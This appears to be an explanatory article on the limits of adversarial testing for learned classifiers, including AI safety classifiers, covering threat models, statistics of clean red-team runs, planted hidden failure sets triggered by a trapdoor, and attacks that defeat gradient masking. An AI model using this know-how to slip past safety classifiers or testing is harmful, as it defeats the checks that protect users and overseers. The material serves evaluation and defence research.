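# What adversarial testing can and cannot guarantee about learned classifiers

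## What is adversarial testing, and what would count as a guarantee?

Adversarial testing is the deliberate search for inputs that a learned classifier gets wrong. A classifier is a function that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email, "3" or "7" for a scanned digit, or "allow" or "block" for a question to a chatbot. A training algorithm adjusts the function's numerical parameters until its labels agree with the correct ones on a large collection of examples. The developers then measure how often it errs on examples they held back from training. An adversarial tester goes further by acting as an attacker and choosing inputs because the classifier is likely to get them wrong. Practitioners call this red-teaming when people or programs do it before real attackers can.

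According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers showed in 2004 that the linear classifiers in spam filters had failures of this kind, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks. With images, the change needed to cause a failure was often too small for a person to notice.

A successful search gives the tester an example of the classifier failing. A search that finds nothing is harder to evaluate, and its value depends first on what the attacker was allowed to do.

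### The boundary and the threat model

Each input is a point in a space with one axis per feature, so a picture of 10,000 pixels is a point in 10,000 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, and the surface between regions with different labels is its decision boundary. An attacker starts with a correctly classified input and looks for a change that moves it across the boundary but leaves it the same for practical purposes.

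"For all practical purposes" needs a definition, since an attacker without limits could paint over the picture or break into the server and change the parameters. The threat model sets the limits by specifying which inputs the attacker may submit, what the attacker knows and how many tries are allowed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, also includes the attacker's goal. Someone who writes malware, for example, wants a detector to label it benign and has no use for the opposite mistake. The guide recommends stating the threat model because a claim of robustness without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. An adversarial example is then an input within the threat model, chosen by an attacker, that the classifier labels wrongly.

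For images, researchers usually allow any input within a distance ε of the original, a set called a norm ball. The distance may be the straight-line (Euclidean) distance or the largest change to any single pixel. Researchers use norm balls partly for convenience. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm balls match real threats poorly, but argue that a classifier that fails even there will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Other kinds of input need other rules. An attacker may change a malicious program in any way as long as it still does its damage, and an altered sentence must keep its meaning.

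NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most submit inputs and read the results. Grey-box attacks lie in between. A black-box attacker's main constraint is the query budget, the number of inputs he or she may submit. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box testing because a classifier that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, while the converse does not hold. They borrow a rule from cryptography that a defender may keep a small, replaceable secret, such as a key, but should assume that the attacker knows the design.

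### Two kinds of risk

Let $D$ be the distribution from which inputs $x$ and their correct labels $y$ come, and let $f$ be the classifier. Its ordinary risk is

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. This is the probability of an error on a randomly drawn input. Now let $A(x)$ be the set of inputs that the threat model allows an attacker who starts from $x$. The adversarial risk is

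$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\Big].$$

The input $x$ is still drawn at random, but the attacker can then replace it with any input in $A(x)$, so the maximum is 1 if even one of those inputs is misclassified. Adversarial risk is therefore the probability that a randomly drawn input can be changed, within the threat model, into one the classifier gets wrong. It is at least as large as ordinary risk if the attacker may also leave the input unchanged.

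The second quantity is much harder to measure than the first. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples give a decent estimate of an average, but the maximum inside the second formula requires a search. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) points out that any attack yields only a lower bound on this maximum, because the attack may miss the worst input. The paper also defines a stricter quantity, worst-case risk, which is the largest loss over every input that could occur rather than an average. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, a single mistake on any of those inputs makes the worst-case risk 1.

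The second formula holds the label $y$ fixed while $x'$ varies, so it implicitly assumes that every input in $A(x)$ truly belongs to class $y$. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) includes this condition in its definition of an adversarial change by excluding any change that alters the label a reference classifier gives.

### A linear example

Suppose a spam filter uses two features, the number of links ($x_1$) and exclamation marks ($x_2$) per hundred words. It computes $\mathrm{sign}(w\cdot x+b)$ with $w=(3,4)$ and $b=-10$, and labels a message as spam if the result is positive. The boundary is the line $3x_1+4x_2=10$.

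Two spam messages arrive. Message A, at (4, 2), scores 12 + 8 − 10 = 10. Message B, at (2, 1.1), scores 6 + 4.4 − 10 = 0.4. The filter labels both correctly, so they count the same in ordinary risk, but B is much closer to the boundary. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the formula for any linear classifier: the distance is $|w\cdot x+b|/\lVert w\rVert$, and the shortest change that reaches the boundary is $-(w\cdot x+b)\,w/\lVert w\rVert^2$. Here $\lVert w\rVert=5$, so A is 2 units away and B only 0.08. The shortest change for B is (−0.048, −0.064), which takes it to (1.952, 1.036) and a score of exactly zero. Moving it any further in that direction flips the label.

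Suppose the threat model allows a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1. The attacker can lower a score by at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. That is enough to lower B's score to −0.1 and move it out of the spam folder, while A's score stays at 9.5 or above. B therefore counts as an error in the adversarial risk but not in the ordinary risk. For A, this calculation is a certificate, which is a proof that the classifier's label stays the same for every input in a stated set, here the ball of radius 0.1 around A.

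The altered message B is still spam if the true dividing line is $3x_1+4x_2=8$, which would mean that training put the boundary slightly in the wrong place. B lies 0.48 from the true line, so a change of 0.1 cannot make it legitimate, and the flipped label is an error. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general version: with linear classifiers, adversarial examples exist if the input lies further from the true boundary than from the learned one. If the two boundaries are not parallel, adversarial examples can exist even when the input is no further from the true boundary than from the learned one.

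An attacker can shift a classifier's score much more when the input has thousands of features. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) considers an attacker who may change every feature by up to ε. Changing each feature by ε in the most harmful direction shifts the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of features and m is the average size of a weight. For ε = 0.01, m = 0.1 and n = 10,000, the shift is 10. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If the weights are about equal in size, the typical shift from random changes grows only with the square root of n and is about 0.1 in this example. So a classifier can remain accurate under random noise and still fail when an attacker changes each feature by no more than the noise did.

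Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier misclassified 1.6 per cent of the unaltered images. The attack then changed each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which left the digits readable, and the classifier misclassified 99 per cent. This attack finds the worst case for a linear classifier, so 99 per cent is the exact adversarial error on those images.

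Neural networks have curved boundaries and no such formula. *DeepFool* approximates the distance by replacing the network near the current point with a linear function, stepping to that function's boundary, and repeating until the label flips. On GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, it flipped labels with changes averaging 0.19 per cent of the image's length as a vector. An older one-step method, set to flip the labels of 90 per cent of the images, needed 4.7 per cent. A successful flip proves only that the boundary is at most that far away, so neither figure can be taken as the real distance, and a better search may find the boundary closer.

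### Three claims about failure

A report that a classifier "passed adversarial testing" may suggest any of three claims, and they need quite different evidence.

That a failure exists is the easiest to establish. One adversarial example proves it, and anyone with access to the classifier can check.

A claim that failures are rarer than some rate is statistical. It is based on a random sample and holds, at some level of confidence, for inputs from the same source. A random sample will usually miss very rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs, for which a million random tests have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure.

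To claim that a set of inputs contains no failures is to claim something about every input in the set. One counterexample refutes the claim, but passed tests prove it only if they cover the whole set. This is possible for small sets, such as the 1,048,576 inputs that twenty yes-or-no features allow, which a computer can test quickly. But if each pixel in a 28-by-28 scan of a digit can stay the same or move one shade up or down, there are 3^784 possible images, a number with 375 digits. When a set is too large to test in full, the claim needs a proof that doesn't depend on checking each input.

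*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) defines testing as running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as giving convincing reasons to believe that it will behave correctly in a very wide variety of situations. A tester who has found n failures knows only that there are at least n. This is a lower bound, and security requires an upper bound. Goodfellow and Papernot quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who said that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Both testing and verification can cover either naturally occurring inputs or anything an attacker might construct. Security needs verification on the attacker's inputs, but they wrote that researchers at the time knew only how to test.

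Researchers can now compute certificates for some neural networks, but most protection in use still lacks one. NIST judged in 2025 that many mitigations are empirical, adopted because they appear to work in practice, and that the methods that offer proofs reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computation.

A certificate guarantees only that the classifier gives the same label to every input in a set, and that label may be wrong. Ruling out adversarial examples also requires a correct label at the starting point and a set small enough that the true label does not change within it.

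Without a proof of robustness, a failed attack can mean either that the classifier is robust or that the attack was too weak to find the adversarial examples that exist, as *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) points out. The tester cannot tell which from the failure alone.

### Safety classifiers and their two errors

The distinction now matters most for safety classifiers, which decide whether to allow or block a prompt or an output of an AI system. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5's classifiers as smaller AI systems that watch an interaction and stop the response when they detect a potentially harmful request or output.

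Such a classifier can err in two ways. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses the standard terms "false negative" for a harmful prompt that the classifier allows and "false positive" for a harmless prompt that it refuses. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives an example of a false positive, in which a filter too sensitive to the word "kill" blocks a question about how to kill a computer process.

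Attackers want false negatives, so adversarial risk is the relevant measure of those errors. False positives mostly affect people who are not attacking anything, so a rate on ordinary traffic describes them well enough, provided the traffic is specified, because the rate can vary widely with the questions people ask. Anthropic's first system of this type, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), wrongly flagged 1.50 per cent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05 per cent of those in GPQA, a set of much harder science questions.

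A guarantee about one type of error means little without a figure for the other. A classifier that blocks everything has no false negatives, but it also blocks all safe content. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that covers 18 safety classifiers, found some that refused safe content far more often than they missed unsafe content. One of the better balanced, PolyGuard-8B, missed 9.58 per cent of unsafe prompts and refused 9.11 per cent of safe ones. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, as a safety margin. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. An update in August 2026 reduced by about 85 per cent the number of biology requests that the system diverted to a weaker model.

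*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports on both kinds of error for a newer Anthropic system. The system flagged 0.05 per cent of real traffic, and this rate is an upper limit on the share wrongly flagged, because some of the flagged traffic may have been harmful. The evidence on missed attacks comes from a search rather than a measured rate. Over 1,700 hours of red-teaming produced no universal jailbreak, meaning no single technique that drew detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions. The paper also gives a reason to be cautious about that result. Participants in a bounty programme sent an earlier version of the system 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and substantial effort.

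## What do zero failures in a given number of tests show?

Suppose a classifier gets a share p of its inputs wrong, and a tester draws n inputs independently at random from the same source. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. A classifier that fails on 1 per cent of inputs will pass 100 tests 37 per cent of the time, so 100 clean tests are weak evidence against a 1 per cent failure rate. It will pass 299 tests less than 5 per cent of the time, so by the usual statistical convention 299 clean tests are enough to reject that rate.

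Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 gives the number of clean tests a tester needs in order to rule out a failure rate of p or more:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is −2.996 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. With results rounded up, the formula gives 299 tests for a rate of 1 per cent, 2,995 for 0.1 per cent and 2,995,731 for one in a million. Even an error rate of one in a million can matter, because a safety classifier with that rate makes about ten mistakes a day if it processes ten million prompts a day.

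Solving the same equation for p gives an upper limit on the failure rate after n tests with no failures, which is $1-0.05^{1/n}$, or about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 medical paper and applies it to AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to these prompts, its failure rate on such prompts is below 0.57 per cent, or one in 174, with 95 per cent confidence. The 95 per cent means that if the true rate were at or above this limit, at most one run in twenty would have no failures. It is not the probability that this particular model's rate is below the limit, which also depends on what one believed before the test.

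### When the formula applies

The formula assumes independent draws, but test prompts are rarely drawn independently. A test set often contains many variants of one template, and a classifier that handles one variant will probably handle the others. The standard correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.57 to about 2 per cent. Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the correlation itself.

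Testers also have to decide whether to count failures per prompt or per response. For Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts. The card reported that 4 of the prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur points out that this is enough to estimate the failure rate per prompt, at between 0.33 and 3.09 per cent, but not the rate per response, even though users receive individual responses.

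Where the test inputs come from matters more than either of these. A run with no failures puts no limit on failures in use unless we assume some link between the test inputs and those the classifier will receive in use. Without that link, all the failures may lie among inputs that are common in use but almost absent from the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another public test set, with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would allow the same check for attackers.

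Attackers do not draw their queries at random from any source, so we can learn little about them from the formula. For example, participants in Anthropic's bounty programme sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Three divided by 569,000 is about five in a million, but that number is not a useful upper limit, because the participants chose their queries, often in light of earlier answers, and the outside experts who later succeeded chose theirs differently.

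### How far a clean result should shift a belief

To work out how much a clean run should change someone's mind, one needs two hypotheses to compare. Kaur supposes that the failure rate is either p, which counts as elevated risk, or rp, which counts as acceptable, and usually takes r to be one half. A clean run of n tests multiplies the odds in favour of elevated risk by

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^n.$$

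A run with exactly one failure multiplies them by

$$\Lambda_1=\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n-1}.$$

For n = 520, p = 0.1 per cent and r = ½, the first factor is 0.77 and the second is 1.54. Someone who started at 50 per cent should put the probability of elevated risk at 44 per cent after the clean run and at 61 per cent after the single failure. The table repeats the calculation for other rates, with the same starting point.

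| Elevated rate (acceptable rate is half of it) | Probability of elevated risk after 520 clean tests | After one failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% |

At a rate of 0.01 per cent, a clean run barely helps to distinguish the two hypotheses, since both predict it with high probability. But a single failure is nearly twice as likely under the higher rate, however small the two rates are. If p is the higher rate and r is the ratio of the lower rate to the higher, the two results are equally strong evidence when p is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), which is 0.133 per cent for n = 520 and r = 1/2. A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean run only when p is below that value.

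Kaur emphasizes the second half of this finding in reply to critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. The algebra is correct, but the claim applies less widely than it seems to. If the higher hypothesis is a failure rate of 1 per cent, a tester should expect about five failures in 520 tests under it and between two and three under the lower hypothesis. Even a run with one failure therefore favours the lower hypothesis, as the first row of the table shows, though a run with none favours it more strongly. One failure favours the higher hypothesis, but less strongly than zero failures favour the lower, only when the higher rate is between about 0.13 and 0.27 per cent. This range also depends on r. If an acceptable model had to be a hundred times safer instead of twice as safe, one failure could multiply the odds of the higher hypothesis by up to 100, and it would outweigh a run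 with no failures whenever the higher rate was below about 0.45 per cent.

The formula also gives the number of tests needed to meet a given standard of evidence. Kaur considers a regulator who is initially undecided and regards releasing an unsafe model as a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator should demand a clean result that cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. That takes 915 tests if the rate in question is 1 per cent, 9,204 if it is 0.1 per cent and 92,097 if it is 0.01 per cent. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items.

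These counts are for a fixed list of prompts. For a red team that adapts as it goes, Kaur replaces the two failure rates with the probability $q_1$ that the team breaks an unsafe model and the probability $q_0$ that it breaks an acceptable one. A campaign that fails to break the model multiplies the odds that it is unsafe by $(1-q_1)/(1-q_0)$. If a team breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds by nine, which lowers an undecided observer's probability that the model is unsafe from 50 to 10 per cent. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to lower the odds as much for a failure rate of 0.1 per cent.

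A second team might also break 90 per cent of unsafe models but break 85 per cent of acceptable ones too. When this team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by only a third, and five failed campaigns are slightly weaker evidence than one by the first team. (A table caption in the paper puts the difference between these two cases at two orders of magnitude, which contradicts the paper's own figures.) The success rate that red teams normally report is the same for both teams, so it cannot be used to judge how strong the evidence from their failures is.

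An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the answer to the last, has run only one trial, so Anthropic's 1,700 hours of red-teaming cannot count as 1,700 tests in the formula. To measure $q_1$, one has to try the same team on a model with a known weakness. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the resulting rate. The other rate, $q_0$, is even harder to measure because it requires a model already known to be acceptable.

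Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, which belongs to a security company, and the argument favours skilled red-teaming over larger test sets. The affiliation matters little for the formulas, which anyone can check, but it is a reason to treat the example's figures of 90 and 10 per cent with care. Kaur chose them for illustration and did not measure them on any real team.

### Why random noise is a poor attacker

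Counting failures could in principle put an upper bound on adversarial risk as well. The tester would draw inputs at random and establish for each one whether any change within the threat model makes the classifier fail. The second step is difficult. With images, adding random noise to the input a few thousand times and checking whether the label ever changes misses most of the adversarial examples.

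The reason is that random changes mostly cancel out, as they did for the linear classifier with thousands of features. If an input lies near a flat stretch of the decision boundary, a random change of length δ in n dimensions typically moves it only about δ/√n towards or away from the boundary. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 dimensions, and √3,072 is about 55. Noise ten times as long as the shortest successful attack therefore typically covers less than a fifth of the distance to the boundary.

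Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that a point drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ around the input lands on the far side of a flat boundary with probability at most

$$\frac12\left(1-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For δ = 10ε and n = 3,072, this is about one in ten million. The bound shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

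Sutton and colleagues then measured the effect on real networks. They trained a separate network to tell apart each pair of classes in three collections of small images, and added two ready-made networks for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs with 1,000 classes. They attacked each image by following the gradient, the direction in which the network's error grows fastest. Whenever this succeeded, they also tried 2,000 random changes, with lengths up to 2, 5 or 10 times that of the successful attack. The table shows the results on test images, and its last three columns give the share of attackable images that the network classified differently after at least one of the 2,000 random changes.

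| Images | Flipped by the attack | Noise up to 2× | Noise up to 5× | Noise up to 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

A tester using noise twice the size of the attack would have found almost no failures in networks that an attacker could fool on more than half of the images. On the ImageNet pictures, which have 150,528 dimensions, even noise ten times the attack's size rarely caused a failure, as expected from the geometry.

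The flat-boundary formula fits the smaller images less well. For CIFAR-10, it gives 2,000 draws at ten times the attack's size a combined success chance of about 0.02 per cent, but Sutton and colleagues observed success on 41 per cent of images. Real boundaries may curve around the image, so noise can cross them in many directions. The attack may also have missed the shortest route to the boundary, in which case the noise was more than ten times that distance. Either way, the experiment supports the exact formula less strongly than the general claim that random noise is a poor search method.

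Sutton and colleagues also show that random noise can work better as a test when a classifier's boundary passes very close to the data. In a model where two classes touch, the probability that noise flips a label stays above a fixed value however many dimensions there are. If a gap of any fixed size separates the classes, that probability falls towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. The gap protects typical inputs from random changes, so tests with noise don't reveal that a slightly larger, deliberately chosen change would succeed. Training on noisy images did little to reduce the attack's success on CIFAR-10 and lowered accuracy considerably.

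### When the tester chooses the next query

A gradient attack succeeds where noise fails because each step uses what the previous one revealed. A black-box tester can similarly choose each query based on earlier answers. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, constructs classifiers on which this gives the tester no advantage.

The construction starts with a safe classifier. A random function h assigns every input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs whose number is below ε form a hidden failure set. The unsafe classifier gives the same answers as the safe one outside this set and misbehaves inside it. The function is random enough that the numbers it assigns to any m inputs are independent of one another.

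A tester's first query lands in the hidden set with probability ε. If it misses, the answer matches the safe classifier's, so the tester learns that this input is harmless and nothing about any other. Each later query, however cleverly chosen, also hits with probability ε, so the probability that at least one of m queries hits is at most mε. For distinct queries, we can calculate the exact probability. Until a query hits, the answers are the same as the safe classifier's, so a tester with a fixed strategy follows a fixed list of queries, and all m miss with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. This is the same formula as for random draws, so for a given ε only the number of queries matters.

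If the hidden set covers one input in a million and the tester has 10,000 queries, the chance of finding it is at most 1 per cent. Finding it with 95 per cent probability takes about three million queries.

The harm the hidden set can cause depends on who sends the inputs. Srivastava proves that, in the worst case, any adaptive tester's estimate of the risk in use is off by at least (εL/4)(1 − mε) on average, where L is the difference in expected loss between the hidden set and everything else. With L = 1 and the numbers above, this bound is about one in four million. The bound is this small because a randomly placed set is, on average, as rare in use as in testing.

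The minimum error becomes large when failures are rare in testing but common in use. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose developers test it on data with hardly any snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region. For a tester who can only draw random inputs, the minimum error is then (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where δ is the share of inputs in use that fall into the failure set. If δ is one half and the other numbers stay the same, every estimation method has an average error of at least about 12 percentage points on at least one of the two classifiers.

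A second theorem uses cryptography to give an attacker the same power. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the classifier misbehaves if f(π) = x. The function f is easy to compute with a secret key but hard to invert without a further secret, the trapdoor. If both parts are n bits long, a random pair meets the condition with probability $2^{-n}$. An attacker who holds the trapdoor can take any x and work out the matching π, so every input the attacker sends triggers the failure. According to the theorem, a tester without the trapdoor has only a negligible chance of telling the unsafe classifier from the safe one with any feasible amount of computation. The theorem requires that the tester cannot compute f, because otherwise the tester could pick any π, compute f(π) and submit the pair.

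The proof needs a stronger assumption than Srivastava makes. It covers testers who invert f, compute f or guess at random, but some trapdoor functions have values that anyone can predict. RSA, the best-known example, maps 1 to 1 under every key, so a tester who knew the design could submit the pair (1, 1) and trigger the failure with a single query. The proof would work with a function whose values look random to anyone without the key. Other researchers have used such functions to plant hidden failures during training.

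None of this shows that ordinary training produces failure sets of this kind, as Srivastava acknowledges, leaving open whether adaptive queries beat random ones on less contrived classifiers. Measurements by Sutton and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks are far from this worst case. Their failures lie just across a boundary that the network's gradient points towards. An attack that followed the gradient found failures for 90 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images, while 2,000 random tries at up to twice the distance found them for almost none. The random construction has no boundary to approach and no near misses to help a tester find a failure. The theorem therefore refutes the claim that a given number of clever queries is enough for every possible classifier, but it does not estimate how many are enough for a particular one.

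### What a limited number of queries can certify

If every tester fails on some classifiers, the next question is which kinds of classifier can be tested with a limited number of queries. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) considers a user who has bought a classifier from a supplier and wants to know its adversarial risk on their own data. The user can only submit inputs and read the labels.

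They prove that for some families of classifiers and some sets of allowed changes, a finite number of queries is enough to determine whether a classifier is constant on the whole set, but that for other families, including quite simple ones, no finite number is enough. A relaxed version of the task, which they call tolerant certification, can be done with finitely many queries for more families, but still not for some simple ones. They also give a sufficient condition for certification in terms of "witness sets", collections of test points whose labels determine whether the classifier is constant on the set of allowed changes.

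For a classifier with a straight boundary in the plane, like the spam filter with two features, whether a finite number of tests can rule out failure depends on the shape of the set of allowed inputs. Suppose the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.1, so that the allowed inputs form a square. Any straight line that cuts through the square has at least one corner on each side of it or on the line itself. So, apart from ties on the line, if all four corners get the same label, every other input in the square gets it too. If the allowed inputs form a disc instead, no finite number of matching labels is enough, because there is always an untested point on the rim that a straight line can separate from every tested point.

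The corner argument extends to linear classifiers with any number of features, but the finite number of tests it requires can be far too large to run. A classifier with 784 pixels as its features has $2^{784}$ corners to test. A tester who knows the weights can calculate the distance to the boundary directly, without any queries.

Prior knowledge of the classifier's form makes the difference in these examples. Four labels certify the square only because the tester already knows the boundary is straight. A user testing a neural network through an interface seldom knows anything as useful about its form.

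Ashtiani and colleagues also show that an attack that needs only a few queries to find an adversarial example whenever one exists would be useful for training as well as testing. Given such an attack, a developer can learn a robust classifier from a moderate number of examples. This result applies to families of classifiers that an algorithm can reconstruct from a small part of the training data.

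### Estimating failures too rare to count

A count of failures ignores how close each test came to failing. Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold, and if the tester can see the scores, they can use them to estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the test. Suppose a classifier scores prompts for suspicion and blocks those above 12. In a test of a few thousand harmless prompts, 10 per cent score above 2, 1 per cent above 4 and 0.1 per cent above 6, so the share falls by a factor of ten every two points. If this pattern continues up to the threshold, the classifier will block one harmless prompt in a million.

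In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones and colleagues (2025) used this kind of extrapolation on language models. They estimated the probability that the model would respond to each test query with some unwanted behaviour, and found that the largest of these probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries. Their forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

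The weak point of extrapolation is its assumption that the tail continues in the same way. A failure with a separate cause may not affect the scores of other inputs, and Srivastava's construction ensures that it doesn't. A forecast from one population of queries also does not cover users or attackers who send different ones.

A tester with access to the model's internals could try to detect the hidden condition directly. Srivastava analyses a "probe", a detector that reads the model's internal state and reports, with some error, whether an input belongs to the failure set. Srivastava claims that the number of samples required then depends on the probe's accuracy, not on how rare the failures are in testing. This claim should be treated with caution, because the formula meant to correct for the probe's mistakes does not do so in general. If the probe is right 90 per cent of the time and the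 failure set covers 10 per cent of inputs, the formula should return only the loss inside the set, but it returns a mixture weighted 56 per cent on that loss and 44 per cent on the loss outside. The method also requires samples from actual use, which a tester may not have before release.

Importance sampling is an older technique for rare events. The tester draws inputs from a region where failures are common, then corrects for how rare that region is. Suppose a spam filter fails on 3 per cent of messages that contain a certain phrase, and one message in 100,000 contains it. Those failures occur in 3 of every 10 million messages, and a few hundred tests are enough to estimate this rate. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with extrapolation on small language models. Both did better than plain random sampling,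 and importance sampling did best.

Their setting requires an exact description of the input distribution. Testers can write one down for an experiment, but not for prompts from the public, let alone from an attacker. The tester must also find the region where failures are common before sampling from it. If the classifier also fails in a region the search missed, the estimate will probably be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the samples.

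## If strong attacks fail, is the classifier robust?

In 2019 Mustafa and colleagues published a training method meant to make image classifiers resist adversarial changes. Zimmermann and colleagues later compared three attacks on that defence, all with the same limit on how far any pixel could change. The classifier labelled 32.32 per cent of the images correctly under the attack from the original evaluation, 8.16 per cent under a second attack, and 0.71 per cent under a third.

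A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it labels correctly whatever an attacker does within the threat model, so it doesn't depend on which attack a tester runs. It equals one minus the adversarial risk. Since any attack may miss adversarial examples, accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. A tester with several attacks can tighten the bound by counting an input as robust only if all of them fail on it. Another attack may still lower the measured accuracy, and the tester can't tell from the result by how much.

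### How a defence can mislead the search

Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient. From the network's output and the correct label, the attacker computes a loss $L$, a number that grows as the network moves towards a wrong answer. The gradient of the loss gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, repeats one step many times:

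$$x_{i+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{A(x)}\big(x_i+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i,y))\big).$$

If the threat model limits the change to each pixel, a step moves every pixel by a small amount α in whichever direction raises the loss. If a pixel's total change then exceeds the limit, Proj reduces it to the limit.

Following the gradient works only if the gradient at each point reliably shows how the score changes nearby. A defence can make the gradient useless without removing any of the classifier's errors. Take the spam filter from earlier, which computes the score $3x_1+4x_2-10$ and labels a message as spam if the score is positive. Suppose its developer now rounds every score up to the next whole number. Positive scores become 1 or more and all others become 0 or less, so every message keeps its label. But the rounded score has zero gradient almost everywhere, so an attack that follows the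 gradient never changes the message. Message B, which scored 0.4 before rounding, is still only 0.08 from the boundary.

Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence's design can cause it. Operations with no useful derivative, such as rounding, make the gradient zero or wrong. Random draws make it vary from run to run. Very long chains of computation can make it vanish or explode. The paper also gives a way round each of these. For an operation like rounding, the attacker runs the classifier unchanged but computes the gradient as if the operation were a smooth function with similar output. In the spam example, the attacker ignores the rounding when computing the gradient, which restores the original gradient.

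Some test results suggest masking. A many-step attack should do at least as well as a single-step one, and an attacker who knows the parameters should do at least as well as one who doesn't. Random sampling should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. The success rate should rise as the allowed change grows, and it should reach 100 per cent when there is no limit, because the attacker could then replace the image altogether. If an evaluation breaks any of these rules, the attack is probably at fault. Athalye and colleagues warn that masking may also occur without any of these signs.

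One later defence was designed to mask its gradients. In each layer of the network, it kept only the largest values and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image altered which values were kept, so the network's scores changed abruptly and the gradient at one point did not predict the gradient at nearby points. The designers reported 50.0 per cent accuracy under attack for a version also trained on adversarial examples. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, which smoothed out the abrupt changes. Accuracy fell to 0.16 per cent, far below what training on adversarial examples achieves alone.

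### The record of published defences

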